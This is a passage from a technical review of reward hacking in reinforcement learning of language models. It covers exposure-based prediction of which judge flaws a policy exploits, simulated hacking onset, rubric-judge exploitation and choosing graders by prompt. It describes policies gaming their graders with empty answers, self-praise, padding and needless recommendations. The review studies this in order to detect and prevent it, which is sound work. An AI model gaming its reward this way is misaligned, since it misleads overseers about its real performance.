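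Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal errors that every judge shares. Agreement between human raters has the same limit. In one of their tests, four judges from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

They also tested whether penalising disagreement helps. A small language model made 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems, and five judges scored the attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest average score gave a right answer for 10.0% of the problems. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement raised this to 10.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a policy trained with such a penalty peaked at a gold score of 1.00, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO with a single reward model. That comparison favours the single model, because the five reward models used for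 the penalty were smaller.

Disagreement can also be used to decide which data to collect. Afrin and Shihab ran a pilot that trained policies on preference pairs from prompts where the judges disagreed most, and found no reliable benefit. They describe this as a negative result in one place, but three training runs are too few to rule out a useful benefit. They also cite an earlier study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which choosing examples by how much a set of reward models disagreed did no better than choosing at random. The reward models' uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors, perhaps because they all started from the same language model.

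Disagreement between reward models is still worth tracking during training. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues in which reward models that performed alike on their training data gave sharply different scores once the policy had moved away from that data. A rise in disagreement is therefore a good reason to collect fresh labels. However, some faults persisted in every reward model in the group, so agreement among them does not justify continuing to train.

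None of these studies compares agreement, cost or delay across many tasks with the overoptimization that followed. They mostly keep the task fixed and change the reward model. Cost and delay could plausibly matter, because the standard remedy for overoptimization is to collect new human judgements as the policy changes, which is harder when judgements are expensive or slow. Testing this would mean training the same policy on dozens of tasks and plotting a gold curve for each. Tasks with low agreement or long delays would be the hardest to include, because a trustworthy gold score is hardest to get for them.

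## Predicting before training which errors a model will exploit

A grader's individual mistakes may be a better guide to what training will do than its average accuracy. The policies that Lyu and colleagues trained exploited the more accurate of two LLM judges more often. The way the researchers measured accuracy helps explain this. They tested the judges on 1,000 of the policy's own attempts at maths problems, half of them correct. Ordinary attempts almost never contain the kind of empty answer that fools a judge, and only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 attempts did.

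When the researchers showed the judges such empty answers directly, the more accurate judge accepted two kinds of them on 63% and 61% of problems, while the less accurate judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. A judge that accepted all 19 would lose only about a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy.

### Exposure

Training can reinforce a flawed answer only if the policy sometimes gives it and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it can expect to earn in one training step:

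exposure = N × p × a

Here N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and a is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. In one run, with 256 answers per step, the two main patterns had these values:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's answers | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Share the judge accepts | 61% | 90% |
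| Exposure | 3.3 | 1.4 |

At the start, pattern A earns 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 rewards. This is more than twice as many as pattern B earns, because the policy produces A more often, although B fools the judge more reliably. The policy exploited A first.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. Policies typically received a few hundred rewards for a pattern before they began to exploit it, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the number of steps before exploitation. In the earlier runs, the step at which exploitation began was about 280 divided by the exposure. For pattern A, the fitted curve predicted step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60.

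### Testing the prediction

The experiment used a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and 14 flawed patterns that other researchers had published. The policy rarely produced any of these patterns, so the team fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by flawed ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the team rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every dose, whether or not it fooled the judges.

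They then measured and recorded each pattern's exposure before training the policies for 300 steps. The 36 main runs used seven judges, and three runs had no added patterns. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of judge-accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

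Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how well each measure identified the first pattern exploited in those 12 runs and how well it separated exploited from unexploited patterns in the experiment's 24 core runs.

| Measure | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate for the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
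| Policy's rate of producing the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. If two exploited patterns had exposures of 3 and 5, and three unexploited ones had 1, 2 and 4, exposure would order five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83.

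For the last row, the researchers treated less accurate judges as riskier. A score below 0.5 means that exploitation happened more often with the more accurate judges. The comparison somewhat disadvantages accuracy as a predictor, because it gives every pattern in a run the same score. Four judges are also too few to show that accurate judges are riskier in general.

The judge's acceptance rate has nearly as high an AUROC as exposure, so a developer who only wants a list of dangerous patterns could learn a lot by testing the judge alone. Predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first also requires sampling from the policy. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate.

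Further runs tested the formula on harder cases. In six of them, the team added only two patterns, making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure was right in all six. In four other runs, a rule blocked one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these, while the acceptance rate did so in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, the policy took only 10 and 20 steps longer to exploit another. Fixing a judge's flaws one at a time may therefore delay exploitation only briefly.

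### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

Policies exploited patterns only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no policy exploited any pattern, even at exposures up to 9.4. The judges accepted flawed answers equally often on both sets, so stricter judging of easy problems doesn't explain the difference.

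GRPO's advantage calculation partly explains this. An accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.73 if the judge accepts two of the eight answers in its group, but only 0.77 if it accepts five. Training therefore reinforces a flawed answer much more strongly when it earns a reward on a hard problem than on an easier one.

A flawed pattern also has to beat the policy's honest work. Let q be the share of all the policy's answers that the judge accepts. The average advantage of a pattern is then roughly

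(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

On hard problems, q was about 0.2, so a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time has an average advantage of about 1. On easy problems, q was about 0.64 and the same pattern has an advantage slightly below zero, so training would discourage it because honest attempts succeed more often. Multiplying this advantage by the policy's production rate gave an AUROC of 0.993, higher than exposure alone.

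The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. If difficulty does explain most of the contrast, developers face an awkward choice, because a policy that already solves nearly every easy problem can learn little more from them.

### What exposure leaves out

The result depends on the flaws added to the fine-tuning data. In most runs, flawed answers replaced about a quarter of the examples, far more than ordinary data would likely contain. Without them, no policy exploited anything within 300 steps. Even if a judge had accepted all 19 of the original policy's empty answers, no pattern's exposure would have reached 0.03, while every pattern exploited in the main runs started at 1.92 or more. Extrapolating the timing rule to exposures that low gives about 10,000 steps before exploitation, but this is only a guess.

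Exposure also covers only flaws that somebody has already listed, and a larger policy might find one that isn't on the list. To check for the listed flaws, the team sampled only 4,000 answers from each policy, about 5% of what one training run generates. A pattern that appears in none of those answers almost certainly has an exposure below 0.19. Some newer judges also seem to have fewer crude flaws. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 patterns more than 1.5% of the time, so the team didn't train against it.

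The prediction also covers only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two added patterns, the other pattern replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure had started at only 0.89 to 1.46. Once most answers follow one pattern, the average acceptance rate is close to that pattern's own rate, so another pattern can gain on it only if the judge accepts that other pattern even more often.

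### Predicting the start of hacking from the whole recipe

Exposure compares patterns within one run. A developer also chooses the prompt order, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt, which affect how soon hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers hack the reward. They used programming problems with known loopholes. In most of their runs, the policy could earn full marks by writing weak tests for its own code.

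How often the starting policy hacked wasn't enough to predict when it would reach the onset. One policy hacked more than another before training but took longer to reach it. The timing for the same policy could also differ widely between recipes, and it varied even between repeated runs of one recipe. Starting rates worked well for Lyu and colleagues because the patterns they compared shared a recipe.

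SimHack replaces the language model with a table of probabilities. For each prompt, it records how likely the policy is to solve the problem, hack the reward or do neither. Each simulated step has three parts:

1. The simulator takes the prompts that the recipe calls for and draws outcomes at random from their probabilities.
2. It compares each outcome's reward with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
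3. It adjusts the probabilities for every prompt, by amounts fitted to earlier training runs.

In the last part, rewarding a hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of onset dates.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a model with 4 billion. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies widely between runs. One recipe added no error for either method, probably because its runs never reached the onset before training ended. Excluding that recipe, the simulator's error is 12.9%.

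The ten small runs take less compute than three runs of the larger model, and the simulator can compare many recipes with almost no additional compute. The team used it to choose four ways of ordering the prompts. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four conventional ones, and the policies legitimately solved slightly more problems before hacking began.

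Putting easy prompts first made hacking start earlier than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. Their explanation fits what Lyu and colleagues found about hard problems. Sampling more answers per prompt also made hacking start earlier, presumably because it gives a rare hack more chances to appear.

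The simulator needs earlier runs in which the policy hacked on the same pool of prompts, and a detector that recognised those hacks. It therefore gives no warning of a loophole nobody has noticed, and is most useful when a developer knows about a loophole but can't close it.

### Rubric graders and subtler errors

On open-ended tasks, answers that exploit a grader's errors usually have some content, which makes those errors harder to list in advance. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using the cheap model GPT-4o-mini to grade answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. Under Sonnet, the policy's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while under GPT-4o-mini it kept rising to 72%. On science questions,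 the score under Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, but grading errors that change with the policy could.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a judge's errors the policy learns to exploit. Before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical criteria gave credit that a panel of three leading models denied. When the policy started to earn credit on new criteria during training, the whole panel rejected 39% of those new credits early on and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, 4.8% of verdicts before training gave credit that the panel denied, and the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new credits during training, with no upward trend.

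An average error rate can therefore greatly understate the share of errors in what the policy is currently learning. Sorting a judge's errors before training could have shown which types to expect, but not how common they would become. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it never stated, or merely touched on the right topic. The mix of these errors hardly changed during training, although the weaker judge made about seven times as many of them as the stronger one.

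### Which biases a policy finds first

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one known bias at a time into a rubric judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature. They also tracked the score without the bonus. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of four features and two tasks.

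The researchers compared when hacking started with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

| Task | Feature the judge favours | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
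| Following instructions | A fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Praise for its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, policies found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded was more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary rewards for good work then also reinforce the feature. When a feature appears mostly in bad answers, the lower scores those answers get work against it. In the two combinations without hacking, the researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced the feature, which would be expected if exploitation depends on exposure.

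This is weaker evidence than the recorded predictions of Lyu and colleagues. It covers only six cases, and the ratio comes from the start of the same run, so it gives an early warning rather than a forecast made before training. For good wishes, hacking began only eight steps after the measurement ended.

Once hacking began, the speed at which it spread depended more on whether the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time. Exploitation of the layout bonus also grew much more slowly.

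### Reading the incentive from the reward

A developer can also change an answer and see how its reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did this with an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The usual rubric reward adds up points for separate criteria. The paper's alternative, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

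| Change to the answer | Added points | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved either reward by about one point, so the smallest effects are hard to distinguish from noise. With the reward that adds points, an answer could leave out its key advice, name one more item and score much higher.

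The training results were consistent with these numbers. With added points, a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With grouped criteria, the rubric score rose to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria fell to 36.8, a smaller but still large loss. The researchers chose changes that resembled what trained policies do, so this wasn't a blind prediction. Still, the test needs no training run and would be easy to repeat on another rubric.

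Sometimes the problem is visible from the reward formula alone. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but the software cut answers off at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Because the model was instructed to give its yes or no at the end, a policy that maximised this reward would run out of space before answering.

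The results largely matched the prediction. Citations and jargon became about ten times as common, while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The whole drop came from a fall in the share of responses with a usable yes or no, from 90.0% to 10.9%. The trained model was right on 65.7% of the questions it answered, compared with 55.6% before training, but it answered only about 35, too few to show whether its legal reasoning changed. The study had only one run, and its reward ignored correctness altogether, which few developers would choose. It shows how badly a style reward can go wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often realistic legal graders would fail.

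### When nobody knows which criterion will fail

*Rubric Dropout* proposes a remedy that doesn't require predicting the flaw. At each step, the reward ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, and it ignores the same ones for every answer to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then adds nothing to the reward on the many steps that ignore that criterion. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score for steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science.

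Dropout changed the peak scores much less, so it mainly slowed the decline. Ordinary training had already peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, above those later averages. A developer who can run a strong judge every 20 steps would therefore do better to stop near the peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find that point without a strong judge. They have the policy write answers given the rubric, then measure how much less probable the same answers are under the policy without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being given the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, while the reward kept rising. In all four main runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

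## Choosing between rule-based checkers and learned reward models for each prompt

A training run usually mixes many kinds of prompt. One batch might include requests for a Fibonacci function, advice about two drugs and a short story, and no single grader suits all three. Developers therefore choose a grader for each prompt, which is called routing.

### A basic routing procedure

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, advises developers to make a task checkable by a program if they possibly can. A program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same score every time, and the developer knows exactly what it rewards. The usual procedure starts from this preference and turns to learned graders when a prompt lacks what a program needs:

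```
for each prompt:
    sample a group of answers from the policy
    if the prompt has tests or an exact answer:
        score = result of the rule (0 or 1)
    else if it has a reference answer in prose:
        score = a model's verdict on whether the answer matches (0 or 1)
    else if it has a rubric:
        score = points a judge awards / points available
    else:
        score = score from a preference model
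    put the scores on a common scale
    compute the advantages and update the policy
```

A preference model is a reward model trained on people's choices between answers.

The Fibonacci prompt comes with tests, so it takes the first branch, and no model reads the code.

The choice of grader depends as much on what people have prepared as on the question itself. For example, a patient might ask whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on warfarin. A rule-based checker can't mark an answer written in free prose. If a pharmacist has written a reference answer that warns of the bleeding risk, a model can check whether each answer agrees with it. If physicians have written a rubric instead, it might give five points for naming the bleeding risk, three for telling the patient to ask a doctor first and two for suggesting a safer painkiller. An answer that does only the first two scores 0.8.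 With neither a reference nor a rubric, the question goes to the preference model, which may favour whichever answer sounds most reassuring.

A prompt can also use more than one grading method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a hybrid verifier that runs the tests and then uses a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety.

### How developers assign graders

The practice of choosing between checkers and reward models for each prompt developed between late 2024 and 2025. Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI project that introduced the name RLVR, paired each of a few datasets with a checking program. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes how DeepSeek-R1 learned first from maths answers and code tests, then from preference-based training in the final stages to improve its language. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's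 Kimi K2 extended the practice to more kinds of task.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify but drops the conventional reward model for other tasks. Instead, the policy grades those answers against rubrics, writing out its reasoning before it gives a score. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to grade and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

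*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what an agent will see after each action. A judge scores every prediction against a rubric, and for some prompts, code also checks the prediction.

| Model | Checkable prompts | Other prompts | What decides the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | A program for each dataset | A separate stage of preference training | Source dataset |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Answer checks and code tests | Preference-based training | Type of data |
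| Qwen3 (2025) | Rules | A model with a reference answer, or a preference model without one | Whether a rule or reference exists |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Programs and tests | The model's own comparisons, guided by rubrics | Type of task |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and test cases | The model's own rubric marks | Whether the task is easy to verify |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Checking code and a rubric judge | A rubric judge | Whether the prompt has checking code |

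None of these developers describes using measured agreement, cost or delay to choose between a rule-based checker and a learned reward model. Moonshot measured how often an earlier version of its model solved each problem and kept those of moderate difficulty, but this was a way to select prompts rather than graders. Developers seem to judge ease of verification once for a whole category of prompts.

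DeepSeek-V4 also changes the training that follows routing. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models, one for each domain, using that domain's rewards. A single model then writes its own answers and learns to imitate the relevant specialist on them. Maths rewards and rubric scores therefore never have to be on the same scale.

### Routing each criterion separately

Many prompts are only partly checkable. Kimi K2's developers used a program to check instructions such as length limits and a judge for those that need interpretation. They added another check for false claims that an instruction had been followed.

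*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to each criterion in a rubric, for questions about images. Several leading models draft the rubric and tag the criteria that a program can check. For a tagged criterion, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the target. The language model scores each untagged criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

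The extractor never receives the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the answer. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because either might solve the problem itself and give credit for something the answer never stated. Failing any essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, so a policy can't make up for a wrong answer with good presentation.

Across 15 benchmarks, this method beat training on the final answer alone by a modest 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The team picked each method's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates both sets of scores.

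### When a rule rejects correct answers

Rule-based grading can vary in quality. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested several graders on 750 answers to maths problems. Most of the problems were chosen because their answers are awkward to check. The last column, J, is the difference between the two acceptance rates.

| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
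|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching rule | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Another rule that parses the maths | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Small language model trained to verify | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model, pass mark of 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, pass mark of 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |

The best and worst graders here are both rule-based. The worst, a strict rule, rejects nine in ten correct answers, often because of formatting. The best, the Math-Verify library, can still fail when an answer lists the right values in a different order. A developer who labels a dataset "rule-checkable" without measuring how accurate the rule is could end up with either.

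One remedy for rules that reject right answers is to have a model recheck the answers they reject. This recovers some of the right answers, but it also gives the wrong ones a second chance to pass.

### When an open question gets a single reference answer

The opposite mistake is to treat an open question as if it had one answer. If a prompt asks for a title for a story about a lighthouse keeper and the reference is "The Last Light", a model that checks whether answers match the reference will reject hundreds of good titles. As with a wrong label, training then either wastes the prompt or pushes the policy towards the reference title.

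Automatically converting multiple-choice questions into open ones can leave them with more than one correct answer. "Which of these is prime: 4, 7 or 9?" has one answer, but without the options it becomes "Name a prime number", which has infinitely many. When Yu and colleagues did this conversion, they kept only the questions that a model classified as having a unique correct answer without the options.

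A rubric allows for more than one good answer, but it can leave out ways an answer can fail. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred a policy's answers after training, while judges without it preferred the answers from before training. The gains were mostly on criteria for whether an answer includes something. A stronger judge can't fix the omissions, since it applies the same incomplete rubric.

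Sources differ on how to write better rubrics. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) derives them from the instruction alone, arguing that criteria based on a sample of answers may not suit other answers. Scale AI's conference talk *New Frontier of AI* reports that criteria drawn from contrasts between the policy's current answers worked better than fixed human-written ones and reduced reward hacking, though the company was describing its own method. The two positions are compatible if the problem is outdated rubrics, because Scale AI's method keeps writing new criteria as the policy changes.

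### Putting rewards on a common scale

A rule returns 0 or 1, a rubric judge might return 0.73, and a reward model's scores might run from −5 to 40. GRPO's division by the standard deviation puts all of them on one scale but, as with the Brier reward, it also hides how far apart two scores were:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 and +1 |
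| 0.50 and 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.01 | −1 and +1 |

The first pair might be a wrong answer and a right one, and the second might be two equally good answers that a judge scored slightly differently by chance, but both change the policy equally strongly. Random differences cancel out over many groups. But if the judge consistently gives longer answers an extra 0.02, each such pair pushes the policy towards longer answers at full strength.

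Without the division, the second pair's advantages shrink to ±0.01. But a reward model that scores two answers 10 and 20 would then produce advantages of ±5, ten times those from a maths problem, and its prompts would dominate the batch. A compromise is to set a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.1, the pair scored 0.50 and 0.52 gets ±0.1 and the other two pairs still get ±1. The minimum should depend on how much the grader's score changes when it marks the same answer twice.

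Yu and colleagues spread out scores that lie close together within each criterion, but if every answer in the group scores below a threshold, the best one gets at most half credit. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.10 and 0.12 become 0 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. This cap helps when other criteria also contribute to the reward, but if the rubric has only one criterion, GRPO still turns 0 and 0.5 into −1 and +1.

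Graders that score on the same range still need to be weighted. Qwen-AgentWorld's judge gives a mean mark from 1 to 5, which the developers multiply by five. They rescale the checking code's verdict to 0 or 25 and weight the judge and the code 9 to 1. The developers call the rule an "objective anchor", but it has little effect on the final score. A prediction that fails the check but gets a mean mark of 4 scores 0.9 × 20 = 18, while one that passes with a mark of 3 scores 0.9 × 15 + 2.5 = 16.

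*V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar blend:

reward = α × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × rubric score

A wrong answer can score higher than a right one only when α is below 0.5. Even then, a confirmed error of a kind the rubric forbids cancels the credit from both parts.

### HERO: learned scores within a rule's verdict

Tao and colleagues propose a stricter combination called HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization). The rule first divides a group into accepted and rejected answers. Within each set, HERO rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If s is the rescaled score, the reward is

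−α + 2αs for a rejected answer

1 − β + 2βs for an accepted answer

With α and β at 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose a rule accepts two of four answers:

| Answer | Rule | Reward model | HERO reward | Advantage: rule alone | Advantage: reward model alone | Advantage: HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | 6 | 1.05 | +1.00 | +1.43 | +1.09 |
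| B | Accepts | 2 | 0.95 | +1.00 | −0.65 | +0.90 |
| C | Rejects | 4 | 0.05 | −1.00 | +0.39 | −0.90 |
| D | Rejects | 1 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −1.17 | −1.09 |

The reward model scores C, which is wrong, above B, which is right. HERO keeps the rule's order, with B above C, and uses the reward model only to rank A above B and C above D.

If the rule rejects all four answers, it gives no training signal, but HERO still ranks them. Their rewards become 0.05, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.05, and ordinary GRPO turns these into the same advantages as in the reward-model column, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels α, however small it is. HERO therefore limits the reward model's influence only in groups where the rule accepts some answers and rejects others.

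Tao and colleagues compared the rewards on the same prompts, starting from the same version of Qwen3-4B. One training set had 2,000 problems where a generated answer had passed the rule-based checker, and the other had 2,000 where it had failed. An answer can fail because it is wrong as well as because it is hard to check, so the second set probably mixes difficult problems with hard-to-check ones. Each cell below gives average scores on four easy-to-check tests and two hard-to-check ones.

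| Reward | Trained on problems that passed | Trained on problems that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.2 / 47.1 | 48.2 / 47.1 |
| Reward model | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 |
| Rule | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 |
| Language model as verifier | 58.1 / 62.5 | 55.6 / 54.5 |
| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 |

HERO clearly did best when trained on problems that had passed. On problems that had failed, training with the rule left the model slightly worse at the easy tests than before, probably because many groups contained no accepted answer. HERO's lead over the reward model was also small there, as expected if HERO mostly follows the reward model in such groups. But that can't be the whole explanation, because HERO led the reward model by 41.0 to 35.4 on the easy tests after the same kind of training with a weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B.

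When half the training problems came from each set, HERO beat the language model verifier by only 0.8 points on both kinds of test. A developer without a suitable reward model would therefore lose little by using a language model as the verifier for such a mixture.

Averaging the rule's verdict and the reward model's score hardly helped. With equal weights and problems that had passed, the average scored 58.7 on the easy tests and 61.4 on one of the hard ones, compared with 58.3 and 61.0 for the rule alone. HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. Replacing HERO's 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger brought no clear improvement, so how the scores are combined seems to matter more than the size of the reward model.

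HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's outputs vary widely. Tao and colleagues credit this with raising those scores from 60.8 and 69.4. But their formula, as written, multiplies every reward in a group by the same weight, and GRPO's division would cancel that weight too. The weight can only have an effect if it is applied after the division or if training omits the division.

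Training with only the reward model on problems that had failed the rule raised the average reward from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to below 20%, and then almost to zero. The scores in the table presumably come from before this collapse. On problems that had passed, the same training raised accuracy to about 80%, where it stayed. The basic routing procedure uses learned graders where rules fail, which is where the reward model was easiest to exploit in this experiment.

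### JEPO: learning from long reference answers

Some prompts have a reference answer that is too long for a rule-based checker to match, such as a proof. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, train on these prompts with JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound for Policy Optimization), which needs no verifier. The policy writes out its reasoning, and JEPO measures the probability that the policy then assigns to the reference answer.

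For a prompt x, reasoning c and reference answer a, the goal is to raise the total probability of a over all the reasoning the policy might write. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound that is easier to train on:

log(average of P(a | x, c)) ≥ average of log P(a | x, c)

Suppose one piece of reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. The left side is the log of their average, log 0.5 = −0.69, and the right side is the average of their logs, −0.22 and −1.61, or −0.92. Raising the bound makes the policy more likely to write the more helpful reasoning and to give the reference answer after either piece.

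Tang and colleagues report that JEPO matches RLVR on maths problems with checkable answers. It does better on datasets whose answers are only partly checkable or not checkable at all, because RLVR can use only some of the data. They measured performance on those datasets by how closely answers resemble the reference and how probable the reference is. Neither measure shows whether a proof is valid, and a correct proof by a different method could score badly on both. JEPO therefore suits a proof with one natural line of argument much better than a short story. It still needs somebody to write the reference.

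### Learned routers

A developer can also train a router to choose among several reward models. One design treats the choice as a bandit problem. The router tries a reward model on a prompt, measures how well the training worked, and chooses the more successful reward models more often for similar prompts.

The main weakness of using a router to choose between checkers and reward models is that it's hard to tell which choices worked. If the developer had a trusted score for every prompt, the policy could train on those scores directly, without a router. A router makes sense when trusted scores exist for a small sample of prompts and what it learns from them carries over to other prompts. If it learns from agreement between the reward models instead, it will favour the errors they share.

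The possible gain also depends on how much the candidates differ. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, policies trained with the eight strong reward models scored within 1.2 points of one another, so even a perfect router would probably have gained little from choosing among those models.

### Choosing by agreement and cost

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, come closest to testing whether people can use measured agreement and cost to choose a grader. They screened 52 language models as rubric judges and used 12 of them to train small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. They measured each training judge's agreement with three leading models used as reference judges, and also scored the trained models.

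Agreement helped identify very weak judges but didn't reliably rank the others. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76, a measure of agreement that balances missed credits against undeserved ones. Training with Gemma as the judge gave one of the best results, but training Qwen3-8B with itself as the judge left it worse than before. This is a reason for caution about self-judging in general, though DeepSeek-V4's judge differs because it gets its own training.

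Cost was an even poorer guide to quality. Grading 1,000 answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. At those rates, the run of 76,800 answers considered earlier would cost about $10,200 with Opus and $35 with Gemma. The team didn't train a policy with Opus, so we don't know whether the extra money would have produced a better one. But the policies trained with Gemma came close to the best in the study, including those trained with the much more expensive Grok 4.20.

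Plesner and colleagues then estimated the effect of always picking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy against the reference judges. On average, this rule would have captured 82% of the available improvement at 0.3% of the reference judges' cost, but on one set of medical questions it would have captured only 46%. Always using Gemma 4 26B would have captured 95%, but they chose that model after seeing the training results.

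### A proposed routing rule

These results suggest a rule that uses the measures to rule out bad graders and then chooses by cost. It is a proposal, and its thresholds are guesses:

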